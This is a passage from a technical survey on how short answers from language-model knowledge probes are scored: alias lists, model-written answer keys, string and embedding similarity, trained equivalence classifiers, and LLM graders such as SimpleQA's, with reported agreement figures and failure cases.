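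Some of the bad examples came from aliases that fit the answer but not the passage. One question asks how many phyla a 2007 study reclassified, and the answer is 3. The database gives "III" as an alias, and the program found it in a passage about "the APG III system", a classification of plants. Other aliases were false, such as "France" for "Paris" in a question asking for a city in France. Accepting an alias can also be a mistake when the question is about the name itself, like the one about Everton's nickname.

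These faults had little effect on the scores, because under exact match a bad alias matters only if a system gives it as the whole answer. Bad aliases are a bigger risk under containment match, because a long reply can include "III" or "France" by accident.

### Names that the lists leave out

Even alias lists prepared for a test can omit the most common name. In the 2022 LM-KBC challenge, a competition in building databases from language models, each system received a subject and a relation and had to name all the objects. The scorer compared its answers with lists of aliases. *Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) describes the GPT-3 entry that won the open track and reports that these lists were often incomplete. The list for the National Aeronautics and Space Administration lacked "NASA". "United States" failed because the key had only "united states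 of america" and "usa". One item asked for the elements in "Aluminum Iodide" but accepted only "aluminium", so GPT-3 lost credit for answering "aluminum", the spelling used in the question.

Alivanistos and colleagues converted each reply to the key's preferred name instead of adding aliases to the key. Their program collects the Wikidata entries of the right type for the relation, for example countries for a river's basin. It keeps a reply that matches the main label of one of these entries and replaces an alias with the main label. If several entries share the alias, it chooses the one with the most recorded facts. This raised F1 from 0.698 to 0.712 on the development set and from 0.676 to 0.689 on the test set. A BERT baseline scored 0.317 with or without the conversion.

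Checking the type removes some misleading aliases that a plain lookup would accept. But preferring the entry with the most facts favours famous things, so a reply referring to an obscure person could be converted to the name of a well-known one.

Words take more forms in languages with case endings. MLAMA, a translation of LAMA into 53 languages, accepted only the uninflected form of each object, although a Russian sentence about being born in Stockholm needs the city's name in a different case. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) machine-translated whole sentences, extracted the inflected objects, and accepted both forms. In four Slavic languages, Llama 2 7B ranked the inflected form about six to nine places higher on average in relations where the grammar required one. A list of aliases in their dictionary forms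 would miss these higher-ranked forms.

Biomedicine is harder still, because its terms often have many synonyms. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced BioLAMA, a probe with about 49,000 facts from three databases. An answer is right if it is among the objects recorded for that subject and relation. The objects average 4.5 word pieces, compared with one in LAMA, so their wording can vary more.

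When asked for symptoms of pulmonary tuberculosis, one model included both "hemoptysis" and "haemoptysis", two spellings of the word for coughing up blood, in its top five answers. For the gene linked to a type of Wilms tumour, its top five were "WT1 gene", "WT1", "RET gene", "PTEN gene" and "RET", which are only three genes. If the answer key has just one form of a name, a model that ranks the other form first fails the top-one test. In the top-five test, duplicates take up places that other answers could have filled.

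Sung and colleagues replaced the subjects of facts with synonyms, such as "joint inflammation" for "arthritis", in ten copies of the test and measured how much accuracy varied. They report no such test for the answers. The best model ranked a listed object first for 7.28 per cent of the facts and in its top five for 18.51 per cent, but these figures don't show how many of the failures were correct answers under unlisted names. A list of a disease's symptoms can also omit a real symptom, and a synonym dictionary would not add it.

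### A reference list that cannot show an error

Even a list that is complete for its own purpose may not show that an unlisted word is wrong. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini to reconstruct 30 entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*, each a group of words for one idea. The scorer gave credit only for exact terms. F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.15 across the parts of an entry, and 71.4 per cent of the items the model produced were not in Roget's.

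Part of the shortfall comes from the prompt, which asked for lists of 10 to 20 items although entries averaged 92 terms. Even a perfect reply could have recovered only 40 to 59 per cent of the terms, depending on the part of speech, but the model recovered just 6 to 11 per cent. The length limit doesn't affect precision, which was also low. At best, about one generated term in three was in the corresponding entry.

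But many of the unlisted words are reasonable. Under "Brown", seven of the model's twelve terms were in Roget, and the others included "mahogany" and "hazel". Under "Dextrality", none matched. Roget used the heading for right-handedness and the right side, with words such as "dexter" and "starboard", while the model gave words for skill, such as "deftness" and "adroitness". The model also recovered none of the 262 terms that Roget's edition marked as already obsolete, but it recovered 10.8 per cent of the rest.

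Boudourides says that a term's failure to match does not mean it is factually wrong. The scores measure how much of a particular book the model reproduced, not how many synonyms it knows, because the key doesn't list every correct one. The same limit applies to any probe that takes its synonyms from a thesaurus and counts everything else as wrong.

### Having a model write the surface forms

A language model can supply forms that no database lists, such as "2 hours and 18 minutes" for "138 minutes". Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Return of EM*, built a method on the observation that the forms an answer takes depend on what kind of thing it names. Dates vary in order and abbreviation, people's names in middle names and initials, and quantities in their units. The method works as follows:

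1. A program sorts each reference answer into one of 18 types, such as person, date or organisation, or into a remainder class for phrases.
2. For each type, the team writes eight worked examples that show a question with an expanded answer set.
3. InstructGPT receives the eight examples for the answer's type, then the new question and its reference answer, and writes further forms.
4. A program scores the replies by containment match against the enlarged set.

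The team tested the method on the human judgements that Wang and colleagues had collected for five systems. (These give Bing Chat 89.6 per cent on TriviaQA, which is consistent with the earlier doubt about the published figure of 73.1.) The main result is agreement, the share of replies that the scorer and the human judges marked the same way.

Agreement doesn't show which way the errors go, but one can work that out from the scores. Let $d$ be the share of replies on which scorer and judges disagree, and $g$ the amount by which the scorer's total falls below the judges' total. Since $d = FN + FP$ and $g = FN - FP$, each as a share of all replies,

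$$FN = \frac{d+g}{2}, \qquad FP = \frac{d-g}{2}$$

The table applies this to the averages over the five systems. All figures are percentages of replies, and every row except the last uses containment match.

| Accepted set | NQ: agreement | NQ: right but rejected | NQ: wrong but accepted | TriviaQA: agreement | TriviaQA: right but rejected | TriviaQA: wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
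| Original key | 84.1 | 14.9 | 0.9 | 86.8 | 13.0 | 0.3 |
| Freebase aliases | 85.0 | 13.4 | 1.7 | 88.9 | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| Wikipedia aliases | – | – | – | 91.6 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Model-written, no examples | 82.0 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Model-written, examples by type | 87.9 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 92.8 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| LLM grader, original key | 88.1 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 95.3 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

Without the examples, InstructGPT wrote forms so loose that agreement on Natural Questions fell below that of the original key. With examples chosen by type, agreement came within 0.2 points of the LLM grader's on Natural Questions and 2.5 points on TriviaQA. Which strings were added mattered more than how many. On Natural Questions, Freebase supplied 14.3 strings per question and the model 8.9, but the model's strings removed far more false negatives.

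They also led the scorer to accept more wrong answers, which rose on Natural Questions from about 1 per cent of all replies to more than 5 per cent. The resulting scores averaged only 1.4 points below the human ones, partly because the two kinds of error offset each other. The method ranked the five systems in the same order as people did on both datasets, but the LLM grader placed GPT-3.5 above the FiD system on Natural Questions, where people placed it below.

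Lee and colleagues examined 50 replies that the original key had scored correctly and the expanded key scored incorrectly. The expansion caused 47 of these errors, usually because the model that added the new answers had shortened a date. For example, it added "Sep 2017" and "2017" to the reference answer "September 19, 2017". A system then answered "September 5th, 2017", which is wrong, but the scorer accepted it because it contains "2017".

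The model had learned to shorten answers from the team's own examples, one of which expands "January 12, 2009" to "Jan 2009" and "2009". Another lists "Gary" as an acceptable form of "Gary Oldman". Short forms like these are tolerable under exact match, where "2017" matches only the answer "2017". Under containment, it matches every date in that year. Dates make up about 17 per cent of the answers in the Natural Questions sample and under 3 per cent in TriviaQA, which probably explains much of the difference in false positives. A more careful scorer could require an exact match for shortened forms and allow containment only for full ones.

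Writing the forms for Natural Questions was a one-time cost of $1.93, while the grader cost about $0.50 for each system tested, so the longer key is cheaper when testing four or more systems. It also lets anyone see which string led the scorer to accept a reply. However, scores are comparable across teams only if everyone uses the same expanded key.

### Judging one answer is easier than listing them all

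A model that writes an answer key has to list every acceptable form of the answer in advance. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* compares this with the easier task of deciding whether a given answer is acceptable. Its main results are for keys that a model writes in a single pass, always choosing the most likely next token and not reasoning first. Many automated pipelines produce keys this way.

One test takes 240 word senses from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms. The model either lists every word with a given meaning or answers whether a particular word has it. WordNet omits some real synonyms, so a correct word can count as an error, which penalises listing more than judging. Another test avoids this problem by giving the model 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", so that a program can compute all the right answers. F1 here compares the set of words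 the model accepts with the correct set.

| Test | Model | Listing F1 | Judging F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.191 | 0.786 |
| Word rule | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.483 | 0.769 |
| Word rule | GPT-5.1 | 0.673 | 0.932 |
| Word rule | GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Word rule | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.881 | 0.961 |
| Word rule | Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.964 | 0.999 |

Reasoning almost closes the gap on the word rule, because the model can apply the rule to each word in turn before it answers. The study didn't test reasoning on synonyms, for which there is no such rule. A reasoning model might write a much better list of synonyms than these figures suggest, since it could propose candidates and check each one. In a simpler version without reasoning, Qwen models sampled ten lists, pooled them and judged every candidate, but the result beat a single list for only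 one of four model sizes, and only slightly.

Omissions are also harder to find than wrong entries, because a reviewer has to think of the missing word unaided. The study planted both kinds of error in synonym keys and asked models to correct them. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B caught 71 and 86 per cent of the wrong entries but recovered only 10 and 15 per cent of the missing ones. The 72B model recovered 37.5 per cent, but it also proposed more than five unlisted words for each key that was already complete.

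GPT-5.1 recovered more of the missing synonyms, 57 per cent, but it also proposed additions to 84 per cent of the keys that lacked nothing. Its proposals are therefore little evidence that a synonym was missing. On the word rule, where the reviewer could see all the candidates, its detection rate for omissions was only 9 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, with a margin of error that included zero. For wrong entries, the difference was 30 points.

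Records from a school-assessment system show a similar pattern. An automated evaluator found 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions in model-written answer keys. This ratio is at best a rough guide, because the evaluator repeated its "fail" verdicts on such items only a quarter of the time.

### Incomplete keys as rewards

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* also measures how much an incomplete answer key harms reinforcement learning when the key determines the reward. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the keys. Copies of a smaller Qwen model then trained on the same task with the same settings, half with rewards based on the model-written keys and half with rewards based on the reference keys.

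In the cleaner experiment, the model had to give a whole number that fitted a description, such as a number between 20 and 80 divisible by 3 or 5. A program can compute every right answer. The written keys contained 93 per cent of the right numbers and almost no wrong ones. Models trained on them reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on new descriptions, compared with 97.2 per cent for models trained on complete keys. The difference of 1.9 points is small, but the models trained on written keys did worse in all six pairs of runs.

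When the task was to give a word with a certain meaning, models trained on the written keys scored 72.6 per cent, 18.5 points below models trained on WordNet's lists, which scored 91.1. The written keys contained only 51 per cent of WordNet's synonyms. This larger loss needs more caution because the scorer also used WordNet, which favoured the models trained on its lists. A true synonym missing from WordNet was marked wrong for both groups. The experiment therefore shows a loss in matching WordNet, and the loss in giving correct synonyms could be much smaller.

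The keys omitted about half of WordNet's synonyms, but only 12 per cent of the trained models' valid answers were among the omitted words. Models mostly chose common words, and the keys included most of those. When a key is used for scoring, its sensitivity likewise depends on how often models use the missing names. Omitting "NASA" can lower sensitivity a great deal, even though omitting "Land Shark Stadium" may barely change it.

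Many answer keys still include few or no aliases. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) trains a search agent with an exact-match reward on 169,615 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Only 4.57 per cent of those questions have more than one accepted string.

Researchers can find missing aliases more easily by checking rejected replies than by reading the key, which rarely reveals what it lacks. They can collect the distinct replies that failed, judge each one once and add the correct ones to the key, as Kamalloo and colleagues did with their human judges. People or models only have to judge existing answers, and the key gains names that models use. The expanded key still favours the models whose replies went into it, so each new model's rejected replies need the same check before anyone compares its score with theirs.

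## Scoring by shared words and by similarity of meaning

A longer answer key still fails on any name it omits. Another family of scorers gives up the demand for identical strings and measures how close the reply is to the reference answer. Let $S(\hat{y}, r)$ be the closeness of reply $\hat{y}$ to reference $r$, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers either average it over all questions, which gives partial credit, or choose a threshold $t$ and accept a reply when $S \geq t$. A threshold marks every reply to a question correctly only if

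$$\min_{\text{right } \hat{y}} S(\hat{y}, r) \;\geq\; t \;>\; \max_{\text{wrong } \hat{y}} S(\hat{y}, r)$$

A similarity score can separate right answers from wrong ones only if every right answer is closer to the reference than every wrong one. Measures ranging from character counts to neural networks fail this condition on ordinary answers.

### Shared characters and shared words

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It works well for misspellings and missing accents, since "Beyonce" is one edit from "Beyoncé". It does not identify synonyms, because "cold" is four edits from "chilly" but only one from "gold".

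When the answer is a name, the result can depend on which form of the name is in the answer key. El Hamdani and colleagues give two forms of the name of the company that owns Villiers, a Paris Metro station, and either could be the reference answer.

| Reference answer | Reply | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| RATP Group | Paris (wrong) | 8 |
| RATP Group | RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens) | 39 |
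| RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens) | RATP Group | 39 |
| RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens) | Paris (wrong) | 41 |

When the key has the short name, the wrong reply is far closer to it than the right one. "Paris" is still closer after a common correction, dividing by the length of the longer string (0.80 edits per character against 0.85). When the key has the long name, the right reply is closer by two edits. El Hamdani and colleagues found "Paris" closer to the long name, so their measure can't have been edit distance.

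Token F1 compares whole words, and it has the same trouble with people's names. In a Natural Questions item that Si and colleagues discuss, the reference answer is "Timothy Donald Cook" and the model replied "Tim Cook". The reply has two tokens, the reference has three, and they share one:

$$F_1(\text{Tim Cook}) = \frac{2 \times 1}{2 + 3} = 0.4 \qquad F_1(\text{Donald Cook}) = \frac{2 \times 2}{2 + 3} = 0.8$$

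"Donald Cook" is a different name, but it scores twice as high as "Tim Cook", so any threshold low enough to accept "Tim Cook" also accepts "Donald Cook". An alias that shares no word with the reference, such as "Peking" for "Beijing", scores zero.

In the legal test by El Hamdani and colleagues, containment match wrongly accepts "the state of Louisiana, United States" where the answer is "United States". Token F1 also fails to separate this reply from a correct one. After cleaning, the wrong reply has five tokens and shares two with the reference, so it scores 4/7, or 0.57. The correct reply "The case applies to the United States" gets the same score because it also has five tokens after cleaning and shares the same two.

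The best threshold for F1 also varies between datasets. Bulian and colleagues tuned it to 0.2 on their SQuAD answer pairs. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) marked 1,688 replies to ROPES, a reading-comprehension test about causes and effects. F1 scoring differed from their marks on 303 replies at a threshold of 0.3, on 51 at 0.5 and on 100 at 0.7. The F1 score also doesn't measure how correct an answer is. Among Bulian and colleagues' pairs that shared at least one word, the proportion of equivalent answers was similar at low and high F1 scores.

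### Looking up synonyms in WordNet

A scorer can use a dictionary of synonyms to match words like "cold" and "chilly". Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoQA*, used WordNet this way to score answers to questions modelled on the American game show *Family Feud*, such as what people usually do at home before leaving for work. They asked 100 people each question and sorted the answers into clusters by hand. For the question about leaving for work, 43 people mentioned showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast. A model gives a ranked list of answers, and each answer's score is the size of the cluster it matches.

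The WordNet scorer works in four steps:

1. Split the reply and each human answer into words.
2. List every way of grouping neighbouring words, because WordNet has entries for some phrases. "Chewing gum" can be one unit or two.
3. For each grouping, compute the share of units that match, counting synonyms as matches, and keep the highest share.
4. Give credit only if that share is 1, so every unit must have a partner.

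The last step makes this rule stricter than the word "similarity" suggests. The rule adds synonyms from one dictionary to exact match, but it gives no credit to an answer just for being related. "Eggs and coffee" fits the breakfast cluster, but it isn't a synonym of "breakfast", so it scores only if one of the hundred people said something close to it.

Chang and Bafna (2025) still use WordNet matching in *ChiKhaPo*, which tests whether language models know individual words in more than 2,700 languages, mainly by asking for translations. When the model translates into English, the scorer accepts a listed translation, an inflected form of one, a longer reply containing either, or a WordNet synonym. When the model translates from English, the scorer doesn't check for synonyms, because most of these languages have no WordNet. A model could therefore score higher at understanding a language than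 at producing it partly because the scorer accepts more kinds of answers in English.

For most knowledge probes a dictionary helps less, since it covers few of the people, companies and films that the questions ask about.

### BERTScore and Semantic Answer Similarity

Neural scorers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that a network computes for words or texts. Words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Scorers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

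BERTScore is token F1 with this kind of partial match in place of identity. BERT computes a vector $u_i$ for each token of the reply and $v_j$ for each token of the reference, taking the neighbouring words into account. Each token then pairs with its closest counterpart on the other side:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(u_i, v_j) \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(u_i, v_j) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

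An optional step gives rare words more weight. The vectors come from BERT's ordinary training, so nobody has to label any answers. The user must choose which of the network's layers to take the vectors from.

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) proposed SAS in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*. SAS joins the two answers with a separator and passes them together through RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, which returns a single similarity score. The model was trained on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. SAS does not use the question or the passage, and it has no built-in threshold for counting an answer as correct. For the reference "40,000" and the reply "tens of thousands", it gives 0.55, while people gave 0.50.

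Risch and colleagues measured agreement by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. They separated answer pairs that share a word from those that don't. Each SQuAD pair is two human answers to the same question, and each Natural Questions pair is a model's reply and a reference answer, as in a knowledge probe.

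| Scorer | SQuAD, no shared word | SQuAD, shared word | Natural Questions, no shared word | Natural Questions, shared word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore, ordinary BERT | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, similarity-trained model | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

SAS has the highest figure in every column, and on SQuAD it does about as well as a second human rater (0.61 and 0.68). The third column matters most for synonyms and aliases, because they often share no word with the reference. The best correlation in that column, which covers 3,118 of the 3,658 Natural Questions pairs, is only 0.31.

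Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, removed duplicates and vague questions from the same data and repeated the test with rank correlations. On pairs with no shared word, which most need a judgement of meaning, SAS ranked the answers no better than ROUGE-L, which only compares word sequences. Kendall's tau was 0.16 for both and 0.18 for the similarity-trained BERTScore.

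Individual scores were erratic. SAS gave "the NFL" 0.90 against "National Football League", while BERTScore with ordinary BERT gave it 0.43. SAS scored the pair "11" and "eleven" at 0.09 in that order and 0.89 in reverse. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus examined correct answers that SAS had scored very low and found that the largest group involved names, including aliases such as "Walter Padick" for "Randall Flagg", a character in Stephen King's novels. Synonyms and technical terms also caused errors, as with "scapula" for "shoulder blade".

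They then trained two of the other scorers on 39,593 pairs of names, 14,131 of which were two names for the same person. Kendall's tau on the no-shared-word pairs rose from 0.17 to 0.20 for one and from 0.18 to 0.21 for the other. The small gain is perhaps unsurprising, since a network can't work out from the spelling of other people's names that "Walter Padick" is Randall Flagg, a character in a series of books.

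### Why closeness in embedding space is not equivalence

BERT learned its vectors by predicting missing words from the words around them. "Wednesday" and "Thursday" fit equally well in "The meeting is on ___", as do two cities in a sentence about a birthplace or two years in a sentence about a battle. Training therefore pushes such words towards similar vectors. It does the same to synonyms, which also fit the same gaps, so two words can have similar vectors whether they name the same thing or competing alternatives.

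This matters in knowledge probes because the typical wrong answer is of the right type, like BERT-large's wrong birthplaces on LAMA, and embeddings place such answers near the reference. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, examined cases where scorers disagreed with people and found that BERTScore and a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier had treated "king" and "queen", "left" and "right", and "apple" and "pear" as equivalent. The problem was worst when both answers were short, since one-word answers contain no other words to help distinguish them.

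Rival answers don't always score high. Asked who committed the murders in the television series *Sharp Objects*, a model replied "Luke", while the reference answer was "Amma". SAS gave the pair 0.01 and ordinary BERTScore gave it 0.23. With unusual names, SAS seems more likely to reject a true alias than to accept a rival. No single threshold fixes both errors, because lowering it to accept more aliases would also accept more rivals.

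Boratko and colleagues had a different problem with similarity thresholds. Their clusters varied in size and specificity, and they concluded that one threshold couldn't serve them all. Instead, they trained a small classifier for each cluster on RoBERTa vectors of the hundred human answers, and accepted a reply into its most likely cluster if the probability exceeded 0.1. This is sensible when a hundred people have answered every question, but a knowledge probe usually has one reference answer and perhaps some aliases.

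### Classifiers trained on equivalence

The alternative is to train a network to judge equivalence directly. Bulian and colleagues trained BEM (BERT matching) on their human ratings of whether one answer could replace another. It takes the reply, the reference answer and the question, separated by markers, and outputs the probability that the reply is equivalent to the reference. They started from BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters, and trained it for one pass over 9,090 rated pairs from SQuAD, which took less than five minutes on specialised hardware.

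On one system's replies, adding the question to the two answers raised accuracy slightly, from 89.3 to 90.7 per cent. Adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5 per cent, perhaps because few pairs depend on the passage and it fills the input with irrelevant text.

The next table shows how often each method agrees with human raters on 5,831 test pairs. None of the pairs match exactly, so exact match rejects them all, and its score is the share of pairs that the raters judged not equivalent.

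| Scorer | Threshold | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | – | 54.7 |
| BERTScore | 0.5 | 70.3 |
| Token F1 | 0.5 | 76.0 |
| Token F1 | tuned on training pairs | 82.9 |
| BEM | 0.5 | 89.7 |

BERTScore scores lower than token F1, and tuning its threshold raises its score by less than a point. BEM also gave whole systems scores close to those people gave. Luke, a reading-comprehension system, scored 89.8 per cent by exact match, 95.0 by F1, 97.0 by BEM and 96.8 by human judgement.

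BEM had mixed results on other data. Bulian and colleagues checked 300 non-matching replies from the open version of Natural Questions and agreed with BEM on 87 per cent. On ROPES, Li and colleagues disagreed with it on 702 of 1,688 replies, or 42 per cent. Exact match had wrongly rejected only 102. Many ROPES questions ask the reader to choose between opposites, and BEM accepted "less" for "more", "Thursday" for "Wednesday" and "planet B" for "planet A". Its training pairs came from systems that copied phrases out of Wikipedia passages, and they probably contained too few contrasts of this kind for BEM to learn to tell such answers apart.

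In closed-book tests, BEM can also give full marks to a model that invents details. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepted replies that were more specific than the reference, whether or not anything supported the extra detail.

### CFMatch and PEDANTS

CFMatch, by contrast, takes up less than a megabyte. It is a logistic regression classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. The features are token F1, precision and recall, together with a tf-idf weight for each word in the reply, reference and question. Tf-idf is high for words that are frequent in a given text and rare elsewhere. CFMatch does not require a hand-picked F1 threshold.

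Li and colleagues based their standard of correctness on the rules of quiz competitions, whose organisers have ruled on disputed answers for decades. They turned these rules into seven principles and had GPT-4 write examples of each. After checks and corrections, they added 3,989 of the examples to BEM's 9,090 training pairs and the 1,688 ROPES replies.

When trained on BEM's pairs alone, the classifier accepted 51.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers to NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. With the extra training data, it accepted 97.0 per cent. Exact match accepted 17.0 per cent of the answers and F1 accepted 47.0 per cent. Without human marks for those answers, one can't tell how much of the classifier's increase came from better judgement and how much from leniency.

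Li and colleagues had expert marks for 371 disputed answers from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* where the first ruling was later reversed. CFMatch agreed with the final ruling on 36.4 per cent of them, compared with 31.5 for exact match and 29.7 for F1. Accepting every answer would have beaten all three methods, since 68.5 per cent of the answers were right. The test is deliberately hard, and it mainly shows that none of the three methods can settle disputes that divided professionals.

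PEDANTS, the successor, adds two preliminary classifiers, one to estimate the type of question (who, why, how, what, when, where or which) and one to estimate which of the seven rules applies. A final logistic regression combines their outputs with the earlier features, so the overlap needed for acceptance can vary with the question. For example, "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5. The first answers a "who" question under the alias rule and should pass, while the second answers a "when" question under the rule for exact dates and should fail.

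People agreed with PEDANTS on about 90 per cent of replies that fell under the alias rule and 75 per cent of those under the rule for numbers and dates. In a sample of 30 errors under the second rule, more than 80 per cent came from differences in date format, such as "02/2018" for "Feb, 2018". A few lines of code to convert dates to a standard form would prevent most of these.

Failures on synonyms are harder to fix. When an answer contains a word that was missing from the training data, PEDANTS falls back on word overlap, so "chilly" fails to match "cold". Li and colleagues attribute this to the small vocabulary, but a larger one might not help much, because the classifier gives each word its own weight and has no direct way to record that two words mean the same thing.

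The grading rules are debatable. Li and colleagues list "Solar energy from sun" as a correct reply where the reference is "Solar radiation from sun", but their grading instructions for GPT-4 use the same pair as an example of an incorrect reply. The instructions also accept "2016" as a year in which the Golden State Warriors won the NBA championship, although the team lost that year's final.

### How these scorers compare with language model graders

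Even with those instructions, GPT-4 was the most reliable scorer in Li and colleagues' comparison across eight datasets, both in judging single replies and in ranking models. PEDANTS came second. The fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier did better than PEDANTS where answers were sentences and worse where they were short. Exact match, F1 and BERTScore varied most, agreeing with people on about 25 to 90 per cent of replies, depending on the dataset. Using a language model did not guarantee good scoring. Prometheus 2, an open-weight grader, did badly on short answers and rejected "No." where the key had "No".

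That was in 2024, and the figures for BERTScore, SAS and BEM are older. Language model judges also agreed best with human marks in the 2025 study by Santilli and colleagues.

The small scorers still have the advantage of speed. For 10,000 replies, PEDANTS took one minute on an ordinary processor and BERTScore about five on a graphics card, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120 at 2024 prices. The difference hardly matters for a single test of a few thousand questions, but it matters more when the score guides training. Li and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 to grade three models over three passes through 10,000 examples would take 21 hours and cost about $1,000. They suggest combining a small scorer with a language model. Given how small scorers fail, they should probably decide only the plain matches and leave every other reply to the language model, including those that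 merely look close.

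## Language models as graders of short answers

A language model grader receives a question, the reference answer, a reply and written instructions, then grades the reply. It can use what it has learned about names and meanings, so nobody has to list every alias or train a classifier on rated pairs. The instructions can be very short. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues asked their graders only whether the reply was correct. Newer prompts can exceed a thousand words, and several build on the instructions for the SimpleQA test.

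### The SimpleQA instructions

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. The team avoided many disputes about detail by requiring question writers to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept the question only if a ChatGPT classifier judged that the two answers agreed. This filter may have removed some questions whose answers have alternative names that the classifier failed to match, which would make the remaining questions easier to grade.

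The grader, also a version of ChatGPT, gives each answer one of three grades. The examples below are answers to a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
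| Not attempted | Omits some or all of the reference answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The full prompt gives sample replies for each grade, mostly about the names of Barack Obama's children, and adds some special cases. Its rules are:

1. Only meaning matters. Capital letters, punctuation, grammar and word order don't, so "sasha and malia obama" is correct.
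2. A reply may express doubt if it contains the whole answer and nothing incorrect. A wrong answer stays wrong even if the model says it is unsure.
3. The answer must be complete. "Malia" alone is incorrect, and so is "Malia, Sasha, and Susan".
4. A number must agree with the reference to its last significant figure. If the reference is "120k", then "124k" is correct and "113k" is incorrect. "More than 50k" is not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.
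5. The reply needs only the information that the question asks for. If the reference is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding" and the question asks for the episode, either the number or the title is enough.
6. The reply can leave out what the question already implies. "San Francisco" is enough for "San Francisco, California" if the question asks which city a company is in.
7. Misspelt personal names are acceptable if they are clearly the same name, such as "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung".

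The rules on completeness and detail come close to Bulian and colleagues' definition of a good answer, but no rule mentions synonyms or aliases. The grader has to infer from "only meaning matters" and its own knowledge that another name refers to the same person.

An example meant to show that a reply can omit the unit contradicts the rule on numbers. It accepts "1.75" for a height of "1.73 m", although the two numbers differ in their last significant figure.

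If $c$, $i$ and $n$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, SimpleQA reports the share of all questions answered correctly, $c/(c+i+n)$, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, $c/(c+i)$. It combines them in an F-score, their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

This score rewards guessing. A guess that is right with probability $q$ raises the expected score if $q > c/(2c+2i+n+1)$, which is roughly half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40 per cent therefore gains from any guess with more than about a 20 per cent chance of being right. Wei and colleagues show the weaker result that a guess raises the expected score whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. They suggest instead giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no attempt and $-p$ for a wrong answer. With $p = 9$, a model scores above zero only if more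 than 90 per cent of its attempts are right.

### What later tests changed

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources and some of the easiest items. To look for weaknesses in the grader, they had it mark each of a set of replies ten times, with its output set to vary a lot, and then read the replies whose marks varied most. These included right answers with extra information, approximate numbers and refusals that didn't plainly admit ignorance. This method finds replies that the grader marks inconsistently, but it can't find mistakes that the grader makes every time.

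The largest change is that the answer key now gives an acceptable range for each number, usually about 1 per cent either side for medium-sized quantities and 5 per cent for very large ones. Small counts must match exactly. For a question about United Nations volunteers, the reference answer is 8,282, and the new grader accepts 8,333, which the old one rejected. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 per cent on the same 1,073 questions, with no change in what the model knew.

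Some of the ranges seem too generous for a knowledge probe. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. The new grader sensibly accepts a reply that is 46 too low, but it would also accept 2.2 million, which a model could roughly guess.

Haas and colleagues also changed the grade for a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one. SimpleQA's prompt gave such a reply as an example of an incorrect answer, but the new prompt counts it as not attempted. The reply still gets no credit, but it lowers the F-score less than a wrong answer does. If the model settles on one candidate, the grader grades that one.

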